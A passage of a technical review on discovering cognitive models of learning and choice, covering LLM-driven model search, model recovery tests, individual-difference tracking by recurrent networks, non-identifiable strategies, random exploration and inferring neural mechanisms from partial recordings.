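- volume: the total number of symbols × log₂ of the number of different symbols
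- difficulty: half the number of different operators × the average number of times each variable or constant appears

These measures can disagree about the same learner. The reward trace can be written as a fading tally, v ← av + bsr, or as a prediction-error update, v ← v + a(sr − v). The second has a different meaning for a, but the two rules make identical choices when a is 0.7 and b is 0.3 in the first, and a is 0.3 in the second. Leaving out brackets, the measures are:

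| Form of the rule | Terms after expansion | Free parameters | Halstead effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fading tally | 2 | 2 | 59 |
| Prediction error | 2 | 1 | 99 |

SINDy does not distinguish between them. The prediction error has the better BIC, by 6.2 points over 500 choices, but the tally has the lower Halstead effort. A search for simple code might therefore remove prediction errors for reasons unrelated to behaviour. This does not account for the finding that people overwrite the value of the chosen option, because that rule makes different predictions from Q-learning and the data support the rule's predictions.

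### Discovery or recall

A language model has been trained on much of the literature on learning, so it may propose a model of behaviour because that model was in its training data. The researchers partly intend this. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026), which used AlphaEvolve to model games of rock-paper-scissors, presents it as an advantage that the language model can draw on existing theories. DataDIVER uses some prompts that request an idea "commonly used in the literature".

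Rmus and colleagues tested Llama, the language model that most often wrote their best cognitive models, and found no sign that it had memorised the text of the prompts. But a language model can learn a theory without memorising the data. GeCCo's best model of the two-stage task, which a different language model wrote, had separate learning rates for common and rare transitions. It resembled a candidate model in the paper that the data came from.

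A recalled model can still be right, because the choices have to support it, but recall weakens the argument that a theory must be right because an automated search found it independently. Familiar names can also mislead, as when the human bandit programs seemed at first to learn from prediction errors.

The starting point also affects what a search finds. DisCo did better on the two-stage task when it began with an established model, with an average BIC of 221 instead of 241. On a reversal-learning task and a memory task, it did better when it began with almost no theory. For reversal learning, the established model had separate learning rates for good and bad outcomes, while one of the discovered models had a single learning rate and let the values of unchosen options fade. This kind of forgetting was already well known, but the discovered model suggests a different explanation for why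 people vary. New data could test its prediction that, after a reversal, people will be slower to return to the best option the longer they have left it unchosen.

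## Testing whether a readable model describes the mind

A model that predicts choices well and is short enough to read is still a hypothesis about how people choose. Several conditions must hold before it supports a claim about cognition. The method must be able to find the right strategy when the data contain it. The model's advantage over older models must come from capturing how each person makes decisions, rather than other patterns in the data. The choice data must rule out rival strategies. The model's latent variables should also predict something beyond the choices used to fit them, such as brain activity or the effect of disturbing it.

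### What a recovery test can show

In a model recovery test, researchers simulate choices from a known model, apply their method to those choices and check whether it recovers the model. Disentangled networks and SPICE both passed such tests on simulated learners. Eckstein and colleagues simulated choices from each of their fitted models and could generally tell which model had produced a dataset, because the less flexible models could not reproduce the choices of the more flexible ones.

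If a method can't find Q-learning in the choices of a simulated Q-learner, we shouldn't trust it when it finds Q-learning in a person. If it succeeds on simulated choices, it would probably find a person's strategy if that strategy were one of those simulated, with similar parameters and a similar amount of data. But success is only weak evidence that it would find a strategy nobody simulated.

For example, suppose some people prefer option B from the start, for reasons unrelated to the task, and none of the candidate models allows for this. Katahira points out that adding a habit of repeating choices to a model will then improve its predictions, because someone who keeps choosing B will probably choose it again. A recovery test among the candidates could still succeed, since simulated learners with and without the habit behave differently. The researcher would then report a habit in people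 who actually have a fixed preference.

A harder test uses a realistic simulated system that the models were not built to match. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) used a simulated zebrafish whose neural circuit was known. An unconstrained model largely missed the input from one group of neurons to another and relied on spurious recurrent activity within the second group. When the researchers pushed this model into an extreme state, it oscillated and returned to normal at the wrong speed. The researchers gave another model a map of which connections between the two groups could exist, without their strengths. This model recovered the pattern of signs and strengths, and its response to the same push closely followed the true circuit's.

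Agreement between fitted models can also be misleading. *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley* (2026) tested models on the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which describe how a neuron produces electrical spikes. The models were trained on the neuron's input current and voltage, but not on the variables describing its ion channels. Training on additional patterns of current made the fitted descriptions of the hidden state more alike, but this agreement did not show that the models had recovered the dynamics. Finding the same latent variable from several random starts therefore gives some confidence in the fitting procedure, but the fits could all be wrong in the same way.

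### How one network can track individual differences

Researchers who compare a recurrent network with a cognitive model usually train one network on everybody and fit the cognitive model with one set of parameters for everybody. Neither model has separate parameters for each person, but the network can still adapt to each learner, which may make the comparison unfair. Katahira calls this adaptation individual difference tracking.

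Katahira demonstrated this with 100 simulated learners in a reversal task whose reward probabilities swapped every 50 trials. Each learner completed two sessions of 200 trials, one for fitting the models and one for testing them. All the learners used Q-learning with forgetting and an inverse temperature of 3, but half had a learning rate of 0.1 and the other half 0.9.

A single choice can reveal a lot about how fast such a learner learns. After its first choice, A, is rewarded, a slow learner chooses A again with probability 0.57 and a fast one with probability 0.94. If the learner switches to B instead, the probability that it is slow rises from 50% to 87%. A network can keep this information in its hidden state.

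The cognitive model in Katahira's test had exactly the right equations, but its parameters were shared across learners, so it used an intermediate learning rate. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between its predictions and the true choice probabilities was about 0.05 per trial, compared with less than 0.01 for the network. The network's predictions were off for about the first 20 trials, then followed each learner closely. When every learner had a learning rate of 0.5, both models' predictions were almost perfect. Tracking individual learners began to help when the two learning rates were about 0.4 apart, and the network could also track differences in inverse temperature.

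A researcher who compared only the scores would have rejected the correct equations. The same equations predicted at least as well as the network when Katahira fitted them to each learner separately.

Individual fitting can create the opposite problem. In another simulation, the learners had one learning rate for positive prediction errors and another for negative ones, and all their parameters varied continuously. The network tracked these differences only partly. When the cognitive models were fitted individually, the true model predicted best, but ordinary Q-learning with a single learning rate did not differ significantly from the network (P = 0.11). Anyone using the network as the standard might have accepted the wrong model.

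Two results are therefore easier to interpret than the rest. A cognitive model that predicts worse than the network, even when fitted to each person separately, is probably missing something. If a cognitive model predicts as well as the network while using the same parameters for everyone, there may not be a much better model to find, provided the network has learned the underlying process.

### Checking for tracking and trying to prevent it

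Katahira also proposed a way to check whether a trained network tracks individual differences. The researcher feeds it 50 trials from simulated learners with a wide range of parameters, so that its hidden state reflects different kinds of learner. The network then makes its own choices, and the researcher fits a cognitive model to them. If the estimated parameters cluster around one value, the network has not kept information about individual learners.

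In the simulation with two learning rates, the estimates clustered near 0.5 after 200 training steps and near 0.1 and 0.9 after 1,000. The network learned what the learners had in common before it learned to tell them apart. The check takes several hours on a laptop for each network, and it can fail if the tracked parameters drift during the simulation or if the cognitive model fitted to the network's choices is poor.

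Stopping training early prevented tracking in this case, but it is risky. In the simulation with two learning rates per learner, a network stopped at 100 steps had not yet learned that the rates differed. Making the network smaller did not prevent tracking, which appeared with as few as two or three units. The tiny networks that Ji-An and colleagues fitted to one animal at a time can't gain from tracking differences between animals, but they could still track changes within an animal.

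Katahira then applied the check to three sets of human data from tasks with two options:

| Data | Trials per pair of options | Cognitive models with shared parameters | Evidence of tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 143 people, online | 24 | All significantly worse than the network | Little |
| 20 people, in a laboratory | 24 | Three of six not significantly worse | Little |
| 40 people, two sessions a week apart | 160 | Best model still worse than the network | Slight |

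In the online data, the network showed little tracking, so its advantage probably means that the cognitive models lack a process. The laboratory data give no clear reason to reject the cognitive models with forgetting, though 20 people may be too few to reveal a difference. The third dataset is ambiguous because tracking could explain the network's advantage. Short sessions seem to limit tracking, but researchers have to plan for them before collecting the data.

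### How much of the human gap could be tracking

In the comparison by Eckstein and colleagues, the hand-built model used the same parameters for everyone, so some of the gap between 60.6% and 68.3% could reflect differences between people.

The gap in the human data is about 0.12 nats per trial. In Katahira's simulation, tracking improved prediction by about 0.04, even with learning rates as far apart as 0.1 and 0.9, so differences in learning rate alone would probably not explain the whole gap. Tracking could help more with human data, because people also differ in other ways, such as how persistent they are.

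Eckstein and colleagues' analyses rule out differences between people as the explanation for their main results, but they accept that such differences may contribute. They found that the hidden state was linked to response times within participants, so it tracks something that changes within a person. This link doesn't show how much of the gap comes from those changes.

The preference for rising rewards is not conclusive evidence against Q-learning. Q-learning predicts the opposite at any learning rate, but pooling data from different people could also produce the preference. People who choose an option again after it pays only 40 points are more likely to be those who stick with any option, so they are also more likely to stay after the next payout. Comparing choices within each person would remove this effect. Most participants completed five blocks, so researchers could also fit the hand-built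 model to some of a person's blocks and test it on the rest.

### Strategies that choices cannot separate

Even a fair comparison between models can't distinguish strategies that always produce the same choices. Suppose a learner experiences a reward r as ρr, where ρ measures how much it cares about rewards:

Q(a) ← Q(a) + α(ρr − Q(a))

If the values start at zero, doubling the reward sensitivity ρ doubles all of them, and halving the inverse temperature β restores the original choice probabilities. A learner with ρ = 1 and β = 4 has the same choice probabilities as one with ρ = 2 and β = 2, however long the experiment lasts. The first is less sensitive to reward and the second follows its values less consistently, which a psychiatrist might regard as different problems. Choices determine only the product βρ, and this limitation also applies to equations discovered by a network.

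Other strategies produce similar but not identical choices. In the online and laboratory data that Katahira reanalysed, models with forgetting did about as well as models with a habit, or better. Forgetting lowers the value of the option a person has not chosen, which makes the person more likely to repeat the last choice, much as a habit would. A better experiment can separate these strategies, just as it can separate the planning and habit-based strategies that share a pattern in the two-stage task. Separating the two learners with the same βρ requires another kind of measurement, because no choice experiment of this kind can do it.

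### Is random exploration random?

Researchers usually treat whatever a model of choice can't predict as noise, but some of that noise may come from a strategy the model can't represent. Luo and colleagues tested this in November 2026 with the Horizon Task, a slot-machine game where people make one or six free choices after four instructed plays. Each machine awards points that vary around its own average. Exploring is more useful with six choices left, and people's first free choice is more variable then. Psychologists call this extra variability random exploration.

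The researchers reasoned that if the extra variability came from structure that simple models miss, flexible networks should improve predictions more in the long games than in the short ones, which would shrink the gap in predictability between the two. Using data from 169,376 games, they compared several kinds of network with a logistic model based on the average rewards seen, the information about each machine and a preference for one side.

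| Model | Correct predictions, short games | Correct predictions, long games | Gap before rounding, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, same for everyone | 80.7% | 73.2% | 7.5 |
| Networks, same for everyone | 81.1% | 73.1% | 8.0 |
| Logistic, fitted to each person | 79.9% | 73.7% | 6.1 |
| Networks given each person's identity | 81.9% | 75.9% | 6.0 |
| Logistic, first game only | 88.1% | 76.7% | 11.3 |
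| Networks, first game only | 82.8% | 75.3% | 7.5 |
| Networks with memory of earlier games | 78.4% | 73.0% | 5.4 |

Networks that received each person's identity predicted choices about two points better than the individually fitted logistic model in both short and long games. Networks without identities could not have gained much from tracking individual differences, because instructed plays reveal almost nothing about the person. Adding identities raised the networks' accuracy by 0.8 points in short games and 2.8 in long ones, which suggests that people differ more in how they explore than in how they choose when exploring is useless.

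The narrower gap in first games is weaker evidence than it seems for Luo and colleagues' view that the networks found structure in the long games. The networks predicted both kinds of first game worse than the logistic model did, and the gap narrowed because they lost more accuracy in the short games. The test set also had only about 140 games, because each person had one first game and only a tenth of the data was held out.

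The test of memory across games has a similar weakness. These networks were less accurate than the individually fitted logistic model in both conditions, and they carried forward only the instructed plays from earlier games. A person's own free choices in those games might have been more useful.

Accuracy could also be lower in long games without an increase in noise. If people give extra weight to the less familiar machine, their preference may move closer to indifference, which makes the choice harder to predict. This can't be the whole explanation, because the noise estimated by the logistic model also rose in games where people had seen both machines equally often. In long games, later free choices were generally easier to predict than earlier ones, as expected if the variability served exploration.

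The study therefore makes it less likely that simple models are the only reason long games look more random. It can't rule out that better measurement would reveal a cause for the choices. Someone who chose left whenever the seconds on a clock were odd would follow a fixed rule, but no network could learn that rule unless its input included the clock time. Luo and colleagues name gaze, small movements, attention, arousal and boredom as possible causes they did not measure. Their title, *Random Exploration is Random*, is stronger than their conclusion that the remaining variability is consistent with a genuinely random component.

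### From a latent variable to a neural prediction

Brain recordings can help distinguish strategies that produce similar choices. Researchers run a fitted model on an animal's choices and rewards, which gives each latent variable a value on every trial. They can then test whether those values predict neural activity on held-out trials better than the latest choice, the latest reward and the trial number do.

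Slow variables need particular care because two slowly changing signals can appear related when they are not. Suppose two unrelated signals each keep 95% of their value from trial to trial and add fresh noise. Over 500 trials, the correlation between them has a standard deviation of about 0.2. It would be significant about two times in three under a standard test that treats the trials as independent. Researchers can compare the observed correlation with correlations between the same neural activity and latent variables from other sessions, which should be unrelated to that activity.

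Jain and colleagues, who added dopamine recordings to a disentangled network, first tried their method on simulated data in which dopamine was the prediction error of a Q-learner. The method recovered the action values and the prediction error. This shows that it can work when dopamine and choices depend on the same variables, but not that they do in mice.

An intervention can give a more specific prediction. Take the learner with a reward trace v, a choice trace c and a logit of 3v + c. Suppose a researcher stimulates some neurons just before a choice and raises the logit by 0.6. The immediate effect doesn't reveal which variable the neurons carry, but the effect on later trials with the same choices and rewards does:

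| What the stimulated neurons carry | Effect on the logit at once | One trial later | Two trials later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward trace | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| Choice trace | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| A copy of the logit, with no memory | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |

The activity of all three kinds of neuron might correlate with the coming choice, but only stimulating the first kind would have a lasting effect. But the brain may spread each variable across many neurons, as the rotated network did across its two units. The researcher would then have to stimulate a pattern of neurons, and the wrong pattern would affect both traces.

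### Fitting a network to a sample of neurons

Researchers also train recurrent networks to reproduce recorded neural activity, then infer the brain's mechanism from the network. A network that matches the activity well can still have the wrong mechanism, even though this approach seems more direct than starting from choices. Das and Fiete (2020), in *Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly recurrent networks*, showed that sophisticated methods tend to infer connections between highly correlated neurons that are not connected, even with unlimited data from every cell in the circuit. The error arises when the model used for inference differs from the true dynamics, as any model of a brain will.

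A model fitted to recordings of only some of a circuit's neurons can also reproduce their activity with the wrong mechanism. In *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*, Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues simulated two circuits that add up an input over time. One used a line attractor, and the other was a feedforward chain, in which each pattern of activity drives the next and none sustains itself. They recorded 5% of the neurons in each circuit and fitted a linear model with five latent variables to each set of recordings. Both models reproduced the recordings very well, and both had a line attractor.

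Suppose, for example, that ten units pass a pulse along, one per step, and an output unit responds to whichever is active. The output stays at 1 for ten steps, then drops to 0. A researcher who records only those ten steps of output can describe them perfectly with one unit that keeps its value. That unit has an eigenvalue of 1, although every eigenvalue of the real circuit is 0. A small model can't contain a long chain, so it can produce a long memory only by letting a few variables decay slowly.

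If a researcher added 1 to each circuit's output, the unit that keeps its value would hold the addition indefinitely, while the chain's output would lose it on the next step. Qian and colleagues therefore recommend testing suspected attractors by perturbing neural activity directly.

Earlier studies identified line attractors by comparing the two longest time constants in the fitted model and accepting a ratio above 2. The ratio was above 64 in the models fitted to both circuits, so a stricter threshold would not have helped. However, the method recovered real line attractors, and it did not create false ones when the connections in the simulated circuit were symmetric, so failing to find a line attractor may be more informative than finding one.

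Unrecorded inputs cause similar difficulties. *Interplay between external inputs and recurrent dynamics during movement preparation and execution* fitted a model of the motor cortex to neural population activity. A wide range of solutions fitted about equally well, from a network driven entirely by its inputs, with no recurrent connections, to one with strong recurrent connections.

### Remedies for partial recordings

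Recording more neurons should help. *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025) calculated that a reconstruction from very few neurons can be far from the true latent dynamics, even when the researcher already knows the equations and how each recorded neuron relates to them. But Das and Fiete's result means that even recording every neuron would not be enough if the model were wrong.

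Another remedy is to add assumptions about the circuit, such as the wiring map used for the simulated zebrafish, though these help only if they are roughly true. *Resolving non-identifiability mitigates systematic errors in simultaneous models of neural tuning* examined errors caused by unobserved activity that persists over time. These errors were worse when neurons affected each other strongly, and were smaller when the model assumed that most possible influences were absent.

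Perturbations can test whether the assumptions have helped. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* fitted networks to recordings from two simulated reference circuits, then simulated switching off one of two brain areas. This changed the reference circuits' accuracy by only 0 and −3 percentage points. The standard network predicted that every trial would become correct, while networks with biological constraints came closer to the true effects. All the networks had learned from the same recordings, so the perturbation revealed a difference in mechanism that comparing their fit to the recordings might have missed.

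Researchers can also fit models to data that include interventions. Das and Fiete suggest suppressing activity to push a circuit far from its usual state, which might reduce the bias towards false connections. *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* (2026) uses interventions to identify latent dynamics up to an affine change of coordinates, which can rotate, stretch or shift the state. This guarantee requires certain conditions, including that different latent states produce different average recordings. Under those conditions, the method could distinguish a chain from a line attractor, because a change of coordinates does not alter the eigenvalues. Linking the dynamics to psychology would still require behavioural evidence, because the method would not show whether a direction in the state represents an action value or a habit.

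### Hypotheses and experimental tests

Several researchers present these models as a source of hypotheses, as Castro and colleagues do with their discovered programs. *The geometry of cognition* (2026), a review of how populations of neurons represent information, says that trained networks "expose candidate mechanisms" to compare with biological data. On this view, researchers still have to test a model after finding it.

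Predicting held-out choices does test a model, and the simple incremental models failed that test. It is a weak test of mechanism, though, because the held-out choices usually come from the same task as the training data, where rival strategies may still make the same predictions. The drift rule that Ji-An and colleagues found in one monkey passed a test of this kind, but results from a new task or an intervention could contradict it in ways that the original data could not.

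Silencing units in a network doesn't replace an intervention in an animal. In *Linear and categorical coding units in the mouse gustatory cortex*, Lang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) recorded 626 neurons in a taste area while 13 mice judged whether a mixture was mainly sweet or salty. They trained a network for each session to reproduce both the recorded activity and the choices. Silencing units that tracked the mixture or signalled a category disrupted the networks' performance, but silencing many other units did not.

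Earlier experiments had shown that silencing this brain area during the delay affects performance, so the area matters, but it is less certain that these particular neurons matter in the mouse. In the published version of the study, only about 17% of the units in each network had to match recorded neurons. The rest could take any role that helped reproduce the activity and the choices. The work on partial recordings shows that a network can match the neurons it was fitted to and still respond wrongly when a researcher disturbs it.

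*Linking neural population formatting to function* examined how the effect of disturbing a brain area depends on the way its neurons represent information. Earlier studies gave no clear prediction, so the researchers built a network to derive predictions before disturbing the real areas. The network reproduced the representations in two areas of the monkey brain, a visual area that responds to motion and a part of the prefrontal cortex.

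*Structured experience shapes strategy learning and neural dynamics* (2025) tested a prediction about strategy in new mice. The researchers first analysed networks trained on a task in which mice judge the timing of odours. They predicted that replacing the usual preliminary training with a different procedure would change the strategy mice later used in the full task. They then trained a new group of mice this way and recorded their behaviour and, with implanted probes, their neural activity. They conclude that preliminary training is critical to how animals come to represent the task. Because they made the prediction before training the new mice, they could not have adjusted the networks to fit these animals. The experiment changed the animals' training rather than a latent variable in their brains, so it tests how a strategy develops more directly than it tests the mechanism that carries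 it out.
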